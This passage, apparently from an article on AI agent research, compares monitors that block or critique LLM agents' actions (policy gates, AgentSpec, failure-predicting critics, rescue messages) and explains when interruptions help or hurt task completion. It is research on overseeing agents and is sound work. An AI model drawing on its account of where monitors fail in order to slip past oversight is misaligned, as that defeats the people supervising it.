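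He and colleagues also ran AgentSpec, an existing monitor that uses rules to block actions but has no fallback plan. On the airline tasks, it raised completion by 12 points for one agent and lowered it by 2 for each of the other three. On the retail tasks, the changes ranged from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 2. So blocking doesn't reliably raise success, even on the benchmark where Reddy's gates did, although the agents and rules were different.

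### Why some interruptions help

The most plausible reason for the different results is that the monitors have different information when they interrupt. The cancellation gate blocks an action known to violate the policy. Carrying out that action would usually make the task fail, so blocking it does little harm. The critic only estimates that the run will fail, and even a correct estimate doesn't show the agent what to change. *Learn then Bet* (2026) derives statistical limits on false interventions and missed detections for monitors that learn rules from past runs. These limits help with deciding when to interrupt, but they don't cover whether the agent recovers.

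Useful feedback can tell the agent what it missed. For example, Soteria's monitor might tell the agent to check whether a flight has been flown before cancelling it, which the agent can do immediately. "Please reconsider" gives no such direction and may make the agent abandon a correct answer. Even specific advice can make things worse. The rescue message for hacking agents helped one Gemini model but hindered its successor.

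A high failure rate gives a monitor more runs to rescue and fewer to spoil. The airline agent that gained 12 points failed about 70% of the time without gates. But a high failure rate isn't enough, since Qwen failed 81% of its GAIA questions and still did worse with every version of the critic. It may not be necessary either, since GPT-5.2 failed 39% of its airline runs and still gained, though that gain hasn't been replicated.

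The timing of an interruption probably matters most in relation to the damage it could prevent. The gates intervene just before a change to the database, when there is something specific to prevent and the agent can still choose another action. The critic often interrupted searches and answers that would have done no lasting harm. None of these studies varied the rule, the message and the timing separately on the same agent, so their relative importance is still unknown. A team can test part of this with little extra work by keeping the trigger fixed and randomly assigning a block with a specific reason, a block with a generic refusal, or, when the action is safe to allow, no block.
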